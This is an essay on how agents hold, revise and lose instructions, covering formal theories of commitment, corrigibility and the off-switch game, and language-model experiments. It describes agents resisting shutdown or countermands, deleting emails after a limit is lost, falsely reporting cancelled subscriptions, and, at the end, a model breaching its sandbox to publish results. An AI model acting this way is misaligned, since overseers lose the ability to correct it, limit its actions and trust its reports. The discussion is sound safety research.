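*Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, 1990) describes a fictional household robot called Willie. Its owner asks for a beer, and Willie agrees but then does something else. The manufacturer makes it more committed. The next time, the owner asks for a beer and then says "Never mind", but Willie brings it anyway. After another repair, the owner asks for his last bottle. Willie fetches it, smashes it on the way back and leaves. Its specification allowed it to drop a commitment that had become impossible to fulfil, and smashing the last bottle met that condition.

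Cohen and Levesque define a *persistent goal* to describe commitment more precisely. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* if it meets these conditions:

1. It believes that *p* isn't true now.
2. It has chosen to pursue *p*'s becoming true later.
3. It won't give up this goal before it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be.

These are the same two ways an order can end in Starr's model, and neither covers "Never mind". Cohen and Levesque therefore also define a persistent goal *relative to* a condition *q*. The agent can give up such a goal if it comes to believe that *q* is false. For Willie, *q* could be "my owner wants a beer".

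In the shipment example, the choice of *q* determines who can end the assistant's goal. If *q* is that the customer is shut, the customer can end the goal with a phone call. If *q* is that the manager's order is in force, only the manager or someone above her can end it. We can therefore represent a lapsed purpose and a cancelled order in the same way, but we have to decide which condition the goal depends on.

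The definition still doesn't guarantee that Willie will stop. It sets a condition that must be met before the agent gives up the goal, but doesn't require the agent to give it up once the condition is met. A robot that heard "Never mind", understood it and brought the beer anyway could satisfy the definition. To obey a countermand, an agent needs a further rule requiring it to drop the goal.

In 1991, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff distinguished three kinds of commitment by when an agent drops an intention. A *blindly committed* agent keeps it until it believes that it has succeeded. A *single-minded* agent also drops it on ceasing to believe that success is possible. An *open-minded* agent keeps it only as long as the outcome is still one of its goals. Here is what each would do with an intention to hold the shipment until Friday:

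| What happens | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday comes and the boxes are still there | Drops it | Drops it | Drops it |
| The agent learns that a colleague has sent the boxes | Keeps it | Drops it | Drops it |
| The manager cancels the order, and holding is no longer a goal | Keeps it | Keeps it | Drops it |

Blind commitment resembles the irrevocable decision proposed by the philosopher Howard Sobel, whose idea Mintoff discusses. Sobel suggests that a person who wants to be sure she won't answer the door could irrevocably decide not to, which would work like handcuffing herself to the stove. Mintoff replies that if she really can't do anything else, she doesn't have an intention, since we can reconsider our intentions. By that standard, a blindly committed agent has something more rigid than an intention.

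Only the open-minded agent responds to the countermand, and only if the countermand changes its goals. If its goal is to have the boxes in the warehouse on Friday whatever the manager says later, it will carry on and may even have a reason to avoid hearing from her.

### Bold and cautious agents

An open-minded agent also has to decide how often to check whether its intentions still make sense, because checking takes time away from acting. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied this trade-off in experiments published in 1991. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette had designed for testing such agents. Holes appear on the grid, and the agent scores points by reaching them before they disappear. It has to choose a hole, plan a route around the obstacles and follow it while the grid keeps changing.

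Kinny and Georgeff varied how quickly the world changed, how long planning took, and how many steps of a plan the agent carried out before it reconsidered. The boldest agents completed their whole plan before reconsidering, and the most cautious reconsidered after every step. They measured an agent's effectiveness as its score divided by the points available.

All the agents became less effective as the world changed faster. The bold agents did better when it changed slowly, because the cautious ones kept stopping to confirm plans that were still good. When it changed quickly, the cautious agents could overtake them, because the bold ones kept walking towards holes that had disappeared and missed new ones nearby. The cautious agents also lost less time when planning was quick.

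Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that reconsidered their plans when particular events occurred, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for. Bold agents that reconsidered when their hole disappeared did better than bold agents that ignored its disappearance, because they could abandon a hopeless plan without repeatedly checking the good ones.

Nobody gives or cancels instructions in Tileworld, and the agent can see the whole grid, so the results apply only loosely to the assistant. But a countermand is the same kind of helpful event. If the assistant can rely on the manager to tell him when her order no longer stands, he can hold the shipment without repeatedly wondering whether she still wants him to. Otherwise he has to keep checking, and the Tileworld results suggest that how often he should check depends on how quickly things change and how long each check takes.

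## Artificial agents that treat instructions as evidence of preferences

Suppose a robot now runs the warehouse, and its designers have turned "Hold the shipment until Friday" into a fixed preference. The robot scores 1 if the boxes are still there on Friday and 0 if they aren't, and it does whatever gives it the highest expected score. There is a 20% chance that the manager will change her mind and phone a colleague to collect the boxes. The robot's expected score is 0.8 if it does nothing and 1 if it cuts the phone line, so it has a reason to cut the line unless doing so carries a penalty of more than 0.2.

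The robot needn't dislike taking orders for this to happen, because a countermand, like a break-in, makes the outcome it prefers less likely. A real robot might still leave the phone alone because it might have other preferences. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may also value people's well-being or respect for their preferences, and that we can't predict what it will do from one of its goals alone.

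The robot no longer has a reason to cut the phone line if its preference is conditional on the order still standing. It now scores 1 if the boxes are there on Friday or the manager has cancelled the order, and 0 otherwise, so it scores 1 whether or not she phones.

However, the designers have to decide how much a cancelled order is worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that thieves will take the boxes before Friday. The robot's expected score is 0.9 if the order stands, but it is certain to score 1 if the manager cancels, so it has a reason to persuade her to cancel, perhaps by telling her that the customer has opened early. If the designers reduce the score for a cancelled order to 0.5, the robot again has a reason to cut the phone line. Only a score of exactly 0.9 removes both reasons, and the designers would have to change that score whenever the risk of theft changed, for example if someone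 fitted a better lock.

### Making an agent indifferent to correction

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study a more general version of this problem. They call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, even though agents with goals normally have an incentive to resist. Their test case is a button that shuts the agent down. They want a utility function that meets five conditions:

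1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. Any other agents it builds also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal work as well as it can.

They prove that an agent will give up something it values to prevent its shutdown if it values shutting down too little, and to cause its shutdown if it values shutting down too much. An agent that values shutting down too much but can't reach the shutdown button might even do harm on purpose so that its programmers press it.

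*Utility indifference* is an attempt to keep the value of shutdown at exactly the right level. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduces it with an AI that people can blow up if it turns against them, and which therefore has a reason to seize the detonator. In the version that Soares and colleagues examine, *N* is the agent's utility from normal work, *S* is its utility from shutting down properly, and *E* stands for an expected value:

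*utility if nobody presses the button = N*

*utility if somebody presses it = S + E[N, given no press] − E[S, given a press]*

The two expected values depend on what the agent has done so far. The adjustment compensates the agent for what it would have expected to gain if nobody had pressed the button. In the warehouse, the score for a cancelled order would start at 0.9 and rise automatically when someone fitted the better lock.

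Soares and colleagues object to this because the agent doesn't care whether the button works, so it won't make any effort to keep it working. If the agent writes software to control heavy machinery, for example, it won't spend extra time making the machinery stop on command. The warehouse robot likewise wouldn't repair a broken phone line, and might pull out a working one if it needed the wire.

The other fault is that the agent may try to have the button pressed after bad news. Suppose a coin toss gives it 10 units of utility for heads and none for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The agent gets 10 for heads and 10 in compensation for tails, so it builds the arm. Similarly, the warehouse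 robot would have a reason to get the manager to cancel her order whenever thieves had taken the boxes. Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating expected values might fix this, but they see no obvious remedy for the agent's neglect of the button.

Both faults come from comparing the value of being corrected with the value of carrying on. People and animals don't always seem to do this. Thorstad's dog picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. Other things being equal, the dog would rather eat it, but presumably not once Thorstad has asked him to drop it. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even when they must give up something they value to do so. As Thorstad explains, one of those conditions is that the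 agent cares only about results and not about whether it has tampered with the shutdown button. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that cares about tampering.

Thornley has also proposed an agent with gaps in its preferences. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the agent would be neutral between longer and shorter running times and wouldn't need to be uncertain about its goals. Thorstad objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem tend to make agents considerably worse at their work.

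### Learning what the principal wants

Another approach lets an instruction change what the agent believes about its principal's preferences. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016) starts from methods that work out people's goals from their behaviour. A robot that watches people in the morning can learn that they want coffee, but it shouldn't come to want coffee itself. Its single fixed aim should be to satisfy the human's preferences, and it should get better at this as it learns what they are.

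"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models a human and a robot as the two players in a game. The human knows a parameter, θ, that represents her preferences, and the robot knows only how likely each value of θ is. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward, which depends on θ. This gives the robot an incentive to learn θ and the human an incentive to teach it.

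This fits well with Condoravdi and Lauer's view that an imperative commits the speaker to a preference. The robot learns what the manager prefers and already wants to satisfy her preferences, so it needs no new preference, much as in Enoch's account of how requests trigger reasons. But wanting to satisfy someone's preferences differs from wanting to do what she says. If this robot took orders from Hart's sadistic sergeant, who hopes his recruit will fail to carry them out, it would fail to do so.

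How much the robot learns from an action depends on why it assumes the human chose it. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human can make two items of stationery, and then the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she considered only the value of her own two items, she would make two staples. A robot that assumed she was doing this would infer that she much preferred staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each to show that she values them almost equally, and the robot understands this, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are worth 0.02 less than two staples would be, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

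*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a related limit on robots that assume people act without trying to teach. Suppose a person takes an action that is the single best choice for one goal but is tied for best with one other action for a second goal. A robot that started out thinking the goals equally likely will then be only two-thirds confident of the first, even if the person never makes a mistake. Instructions can avoid this problem because people choose them for what they convey. *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (2026) describes inverse reward design, a method that applies the same idea to a written reward function by treating it as evidence of what its designer really wanted.

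### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this approach to study when a robot would let a human stop it. The robot is considering an action. It can bypass the human and act, switch itself off, or tell her what it proposes and wait for her to either let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. She knows which, but the robot doesn't. In the last row, *e* is the probability that she makes the wrong decision.

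| What the robot does | Value if the action is good | Value if the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for a human who never errs | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Waits for a human who errs at rate *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −10*e* | 6 − 10*e* |

If she never errs, waiting is worth 4 more than going ahead, because she stops the robot only when the action would be bad for her. The robot would be just as willing to have her stop it as to have her let it proceed. This wouldn't hold if the switch worked at random. For example, a robot would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed to a power cut in a thunderstorm, because the lightning would teach it nothing about her preferences.

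The advantage of waiting shrinks as she makes more mistakes, and it disappears when *e* reaches 0.4, which is also the probability that the action is bad. If the action is good with probability *p*, and *p* is at least one half, going ahead is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Waiting is therefore better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, the probability that the action is bad. In this example, the robot defers to her only while she is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good would go ahead without waiting for a human who errs 6% of the time.

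A constant error rate is a simplification, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that the human is more likely to make mistakes when little is at stake. They still find that the robot has less reason to wait for her decision as it becomes more certain of what she wants or she becomes less reliable. We sometimes want this, since a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. They also warn designers against making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't do much for them.

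### When the robot should just obey

In this design, obedience is useful only as a way of serving the principal. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always obeys its principal with one that infers her preferences from all her orders so far and acts on its best estimate. If she never gives a wrong order, the best robot always obeys. If she sometimes does, the best robot that infers her preferences serves her better than the obedient one, because a long series of orders is better evidence of what she wants than a single order, which may be a mistake. In the paper's simulations, the inferring robot obeyed less often as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her.

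The comparison can have the opposite result if the robot has overlooked something the manager cares about. Suppose it thinks she cares only about how soon a shipment leaves. She may want the boxes to go as early or as late as possible, so the robot can explain an order to send them on Monday or on Friday. But she tells it to send them on Wednesday, the only day the customer is open. None of the preferences the robot has considered would make Wednesday the best day, so it treats her order as a mistake and picks another day.

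Milli and colleagues find that robots that fail to consider some of a person's concerns obey too little and can do worse than a robot that always obeys. Robots that consider too many possible concerns obey more than they need to but still do well. The researchers suggest that a robot always obey its first few orders and check how many of them it can explain. It should then keep obeying unless it can explain nearly all of them.

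Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (CIRL is short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), objects that the off-switch result depends on the robot having correct beliefs about what the human might want, whereas a stop button is meant for cases where something has gone wrong. Carey's robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. One robot in ten has a programming error that turns a minus into a plus, so it values the risky action at 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the human says.

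The bad outcome occurs in 5% of cases and contributes −2.5 to the average. The other cases are worth at most 2 each, so the average is negative. Giving the human a stop button doesn't help, because the faulty robot treats an order to stop as evidence about which of the two possible sets of preferences she has, and it thinks the risky action is best under both. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to stop on command, she can order the safe action and stop any robot that disobeys. This is worth 0.9 on average, but she loses the benefit if the robot can bypass the point where she could stop it.

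Soares and colleagues had already made a similar point with a system that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is uncertain how. It would learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it is uncertain only about how to achieve its goal, not about whether the goal is right.

Later work adds cases in which deference fails even without a programming error. In one example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a human wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Her AI assistant knows only whether the deletion code is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

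| Her system | Value of running older code | Value of running newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks the human, she does best to say no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If it runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average rises to 7/4. The assistant then benefits a perfectly rational human by sometimes acting without asking her. Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information can even make the best assistant defer to her less.

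*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an agent might not defer. The agent may not value learning, and it may not be certain to learn what we actually prefer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic difficulty that the off-switch result applies only to an agent already trying to satisfy a human's preferences, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It instead proposes a way to modify any goal so that an agent with that goal will accept correction.

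### What each design does with a countermand

Suppose the manager says "Hold the shipment" and later "Send it now", and the robot thinks each of her orders has a 90% chance of matching her preference. If the robot starts with no idea which she prefers, the first order makes it 90% confident that she prefers holding. The second order is equally strong evidence for sending, so the robot's confidence falls back to 50%. If she had said "Hold the shipment" twice before saying "Send it now", the robot would end up 90% confident that she prefers holding.

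This happens because θ stays fixed in the basic theory, so the robot treats all her orders as evidence about the same preference. In Veltman's theory, by contrast, repeating an accepted instruction changes nothing. Designers can solve the problem by letting the robot infer that circumstances have changed. It could conclude, for example, that she has always wanted the boxes to arrive when the customer is open, and has just learned that he is. But they then have to build in an assumption about how often such changes happen, whereas in a plan they can just add a rule that her later order replaces her earlier one.

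| How the robot represents the order | What a countermand does | Does the robot have a reason to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed preference for holding | Leaves the preference as it was | Yes |
| A preference with utility indifference | Changes which outcome the robot pursues | No, but it has no reason to keep the phone working either |
| A plan to hold while the order stands | Ends the plan, if there is a rule for dropping it | Not from the plan itself |
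| Evidence of what the manager prefers | Changes what the robot believes she prefers | Only if it trusts its own judgement more than hers |

The plan in the third row, to hold the boxes while the order stands, has the advantage of not needing a value for the case where the manager cancels. A conditional preference needs one, and if that value is wrong, the robot will try to cause or prevent the cancellation. Still, the robot may have adopted the plan because it prefers some further outcome, such as a full warehouse, and that preference can give it a reason to cut the phone line. Carey's hard-coded robot likewise obeys every order to stop but has a reason to avoid receiving one.

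The robot in the last row never accepts an order in Hart's sense. It always decides on the merits and treats the order as part of its evidence about them, just as it would treat an overheard remark about what the manager wanted. This makes it quick to notice when an order has lost its purpose. If the customer phones to say that he is open, the robot can work out that the manager would probably want the boxes sent. But it may also send them when she was holding them until the customer paid.

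The designs can be combined. Carey suggests a robot that learns its principal's preferences but also has a small, carefully checked module that can override its actions when she tells it to stop. The robot would need to have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the rest of its software were wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reports that a small set of utility functions is enough to guarantee corrigibility in a version of the game that Garber and colleagues devised. The guarantee applies only to an agent that has those utilities, so it still depends on the programmers building them in correctly.

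## How language-model agents keep and lose instructions

A designer who builds a robot around a utility function or a stored plan knows where each instruction goes, but this is less obvious with a language model. Suppose a language-model agent now runs the warehouse, and the manager types, "Hold the shipment until Friday."

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To turn it into an agent, developers add an ordinary program, called a scaffold, that carries out the commands the model writes, such as one to book a courier, and adds the results to the text. The model's output depends on the text in its context window and on its weights, the numbers its developers set by training it. The weights don't change while the agent works for the manager, so her instruction can affect what it does on Wednesday only if her sentence, or something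 based on it, is still in the text the model receives that day.

An instruction to such an agent can reside in four places:

| Where it resides | How it persists | How someone revises it | How the agent can lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The scaffold gives it to the model again at every step | By adding a later message, which leaves the earlier one in the text | The scaffold cuts or summarises the text when it gets too long |
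| Saved notes | A file or register outlasts the text | By editing or deleting the entry | Nobody writes it down, or the agent doesn't read the notes again |
| System message | The developer's program puts it at the start of every conversation | By editing the message | The agent follows a user or its own earlier behaviour instead |
| Trained dispositions | The weights carry it into every conversation | By training the model again | Later training for a different task weakens it |

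Unlike the plans and rankings in the formal theories, a context window contains the orders themselves but not the result of accepting them. When Veltman's hearer accepts an order, his plan changes, and he no longer needs the order. If a language-model agent answers the manager's first message with "I'll hold it," the reply only adds text to the window. When she writes "Send it now" on Wednesday, her first message is still there, and the model has to work out which message applies whenever it acts.

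If the agent ships the boxes on Tuesday, her instruction may have been missing from its text. The agent may also have had the instruction but misread it, ranked another above it or disregarded it. Saving a copy of the instruction would help only if it was missing.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In Veltman's theory, an agent who accepts "Email the customer" and then "Don't ship today" ends up with the same plan as one who accepts both at once. Language models don't reliably behave this way. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code and solving word problems, and split each into pieces. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem, the simulated user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and mentions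 only later that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

The researchers tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, the models scored 39% lower when they received an instruction in pieces over the conversation than when they received it whole. When they received all the pieces together as a list, they scored about 95% as high as with the whole instruction, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

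All the pieces of the instruction were in the conversation by the end, so the models hadn't lost them. Laban and colleagues found that the models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full answer too early and then rely on that answer when new details arrived. Repeating the user's earlier messages helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the full instruction and 59.1 with the pieces. It scored 65.3 when the user repeated all the earlier pieces in every message, and 76.6 when the user restated everything once at the end. In both cases, its own early answers were still in the conversation.

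Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, reply that the models are capable enough but misread what the user means. They report that a method for correcting this misreading greatly reduces the drop. On either explanation, an instruction can be present and still fail to guide the model. The size of the drop is less informative now because the 15 models all date from 2025 or earlier.

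### An agent's own past behaviour

Early answers are one example of a more general problem. An agent's text contains a record of its own actions as well as its principal's instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this with four models from 2024, each acting as portfolio manager for a fictional investment firm. In one experiment, the system message told the agent to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but first to maximise profits until the firm reached a financial target. The temporary goal suspended the original goal without cancelling it, so the agent had to notice when the firm reached the target, then start buying low-emission stocks and sell the high-emission ones.

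The longer the agents had pursued profit, the less reliably they returned to the original goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 runs, but under the hardest conditions it kept some stocks it should have sold. All the models were worse at selling stocks they already held than at choosing new ones.

The system message was in the text throughout, so the researchers looked for other causes of the drift. They replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. They then kept the original messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings. The agents drifted more as the number of random strings increased. Arike and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly copying patterns in their own past behaviour. They call the evidence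 for this suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

At the end of some runs, the agents also had to state their goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong one, while GPT-4o mini usually named a goal close to the temporary one. So, at least in what it wrote, GPT-4o mini had replaced its principal's goal rather than just failing to carry it out.

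Newer models seem at first to drift much less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the same simulated firm and told agents to maximise profits while stakeholders sent messages urging them to care about the environment. Over 30 rounds, GPT-4o mini drifted, but the newer models barely did. The researchers then had each newer model take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on drifting. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason at length before acting usually seemed to identify the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently stuck to it.

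GPT-5 mini did so only when the system message was explicit. In an earlier version, it was told to use its whole budget for profit but not that this included stocks the firm already held, and it often left some of those stocks alone. Someone who saw only its trades might have thought it was disregarding the instruction, when the instruction was unclear.

### When a summary replaces the conversation

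Agents that work for hours can produce more text than fits in the context window. Most scaffolds handle this by compaction. When the window is nearly full, the scaffold has a model summarise the work so far, deletes the original text and lets the agent continue from the summary. If the summary omits an instruction, the agent loses it unless it is also recorded somewhere else.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox, asked it to suggest emails to delete, and added, "Don't act until I tell you to." Once the text passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced it with a summary, and a scripted user told the agent to carry on but did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before the summary in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails after the summary in 30 of them.

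The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. We can separate the sessions as follows:

| Summary | Sessions | Sessions with deletions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the instruction | 75 | 28 | 37% |
| Keeps the instruction | 25 | 2 | 8% |

The missing instruction therefore seems to explain most, but not all, of the deletions. When the user restated it immediately after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions. One possible reason is that a summary can change the task as well as omit a restriction on it. In a session that the researchers describe in detail, the summary changed the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails and spam. An agent that reads this summary and then "Don't act until I tell you to" has conflicting descriptions of its job.

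*The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports that agents never crossed the limits on what they were allowed to do when a summary preserved those limits, but crossed them in 87% of runs when the summary omitted them.

Wang and colleagues call instructions like the one about the inbox *side constraints*. Removing one leaves the task the same but makes more ways of doing it acceptable. In a larger test, they inserted such constraints into long conversations and found that, on average, 17% survived compaction. A constraint was more likely to survive if the conversation was shorter, if it appeared near the end of a long one, or if the user repeated it or called it important. Constraints on how to do the work were the least likely to survive. Results varied widely between methods. One that kept only the last five turns retained almost none of the constraints, because the user had stated them at the start.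 GPT-5.4 mini, the best summariser in the test, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested more capable models on longer tasks. In one task, the agent had to rebuild a piece of software without copying the original, wrapping it in new code or using the internet. The prompt for each summary included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, but the first summary omitted about one of the three rules on average. The average rose to about two by the tenth summary and 2.65 by the thirtieth. Each summary draws on the previous one, so an omitted rule cannot be recovered. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

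The cheating in this experiment started before the first summary, so these omissions did not start it. In those runs, the agents disregarded or misread rules that were still in the text. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may have caused the omissions, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it.

They also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which summaries kept 81% of users' constraints. This figure and the 17% measure different things, because over a third of the constraints in the coding sessions described features of the software. Summaries lost only 6% of those, compared with 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone.

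The agent can often recover a lost feature from its files, because a half-written program shows what it is supposed to do. Similarly, a half-loaded van shows that someone has decided to ship, but not that the manager ruled out the firm on Mill Street. On Bratman's account, a plan gives us things to work out and also rules out options that don't fit it. These summaries mostly preserve the work still to do but lose much of what the plan ruled out. The agent can then make good progress while doing things its principal prohibited, and a benchmark that scores only the finished product won't reveal this. In the experiments by Salle and colleagues, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed when the scaffold summarised their work more or less often.

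### Keeping a separate list

Since summaries mix instructions with everything else, one remedy is to store the instructions separately. Wang and colleagues use a small language model that reads only the user's messages and copies any side constraint into a register. The scaffold then adds the register to every summary. This method kept between 90% and 95% of the constraints. When the agent had to choose between an action that respected a constraint and one that didn't, it chose correctly at least 93% of the time with the register and about 54% of the time with only the summary.

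The register is in effect a To-Do List of the kind Portner proposed, and it has the same weakness when instructions change, because Wang and colleagues' update rule only adds constraints. If the user writes, "Don't delete anything until I confirm," and later, "Go ahead and delete the spam," the register still contains the ban. The agent can obey the later message while it remains in context, but if the next summary omits the permission, the ban applies again. The register needs a rule for removing entries, such as Veltman's rule for permissions, and a way to record exceptions to standing orders.

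In one method that Salle and colleagues tried, the scaffold saved the full conversation to a file before summarising it and gave the agent the file's location. The agents' scores didn't improve, and on one benchmark GPT-5.3-Codex did worse. The scores don't show whether the agents followed the rules more often, but an agent that doesn't know an instruction is missing has no particular reason to look for it.

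### Whose instruction counts

A register records what a user said, but not whether the user had the authority to say it. Developers use system messages partly to indicate that authority. For example, a company that offers a shopping assistant can put its own instructions in the system message, and model developers have trained models to give such messages priority over what customers type. The priority comes from this training rather than from the text itself, so for a model without it, a system message is only the first text in the context window.

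Menon and colleagues tested this disposition by giving the agent a system message that told it to maximise profits, followed at once by a user message that told it to minimise emissions. In a separate experiment, they let an agent pursue profit for 15 rounds and then edited the system message so that it had always, as far as the text showed, told the agent to minimise emissions. Most models passed one test and failed the other, or failed both:

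| Model | When a user contradicts the system message | When someone edits the system message midway |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini | Follows the system message | Adopts the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Follows the user | Adopts the new goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Mostly follows the system message | Keeps the old goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard version | Follows the user | Keeps the old goal |

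A model that holds to its instructions in one situation may therefore lose them in another. Qwen3-235B mostly resisted the user's competing instruction, but its own earlier trades kept it pursuing a goal that its instructions no longer mentioned. Gemini 2.5 Flash readily dropped the old goal, so it probably failed the other test because it ranked the user's request above the system message. Menon and colleagues suggest that training models to help users may lead them to do this. They couldn't tell whether the models that kept the old goal had missed the edit or had noticed it and continued anyway. The models in the table date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

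The edit is also an odd way to change someone's instructions. When a manager changes her mind, she tells her assistant, so he knows he was holding the boxes because of an earlier order. After the edit, the agent appears to have pursued profit for 15 rounds against explicit instructions. A message such as "From now on, minimise emissions" would change the goal and also explain the earlier trades.

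When two instructions come from the same person and neither replaces the other, ranking them by authority doesn't settle which to follow. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for whether agents know when not to act, counts a response as correct only if the agent points out the contradiction and asks for clarification, so an agent that silently drops one instruction fails. Asking for clarification suits the patient whose two doctors disagree about milk, but not "Send it now", where the manager has obviously changed her mind. The agent has to recognise when a new instruction cancels an earlier one before it can decide whether there is a conflict to report.

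The way an instruction reaches an agent may also leave its author unclear. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a test in which an agent is checking the health of a server when an order to halt arrives. In one version the order is a message in the conversation, and in the other it appears at the end of the output from a command the agent has just run. Such an order from a server may be legitimate, but agents need to be wary of instructions in the material they read, because anyone who can write a web page or a file could put one there.

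### Withdrawing one instruction and keeping the rest

When the manager cancels the order to hold the shipment, the agent should cancel the courier it booked for Friday but still file the invoices. *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026) calls this *selective withdrawal*. The agent suspends the actions whose reasons no longer hold, continues the others, and resumes a suspended action only after someone has fixed the problem that stopped it. Computer scientists have long had systems that do this by recording which conclusions depend on which premises, but a language model has no such record unless someone gives it one.

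Abouzahra (2026), in *NAQD Env*, built 350 artificial scenarios to measure selective withdrawal. Each scenario states which actions depend on which facts and permissions, and fixed rules determine the right response to each change. Three open-weight models went through every scenario with three different prompts, for a total of 3,150 runs. The models suspended at most 6% of the actions they should have suspended, never correctly resumed an action, and matched the rules from start to finish in only one run.

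This is a very poor result, especially since the models didn't have to find out which facts had changed or whether a stop order was genuine. It may be weak evidence about the most capable models, though, and the scenarios require exact agreement with rules that an ordinary manager would never spell out. Still, it shows that an agent told to stop something must not only understand the order but also work out what else depended on the thing it is stopping. Veltman's 2007 rule got this second part wrong in the case of the courier.

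Some agents also end a task too early. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act for consumers, including on cancelling a subscription when the company offers a discount or a pause instead. Unless the user had ruled out such offers in advance, the agents misread "cancel" as leaving room for them. In 184 of 440 runs where the company put up obstacles and the subscription stayed active, the agents told the user they had cancelled it. More than half of these false reports came from one very small model.

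Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent may drop a persistent goal once it believes the goal has been achieved. An agent that wrongly believes it has cancelled a subscription is therefore allowed to stop. The user, who reads that the task is done, has no reason to repeat the instruction.

### Cases from real use

Outside experiments, it is often harder to find out why an agent departed from its instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work on its own for very long periods. During internal use, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. The contest's own instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing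 site, and the model followed those. When its sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep it from reaching outside systems, blocked the submission, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the results publicly.

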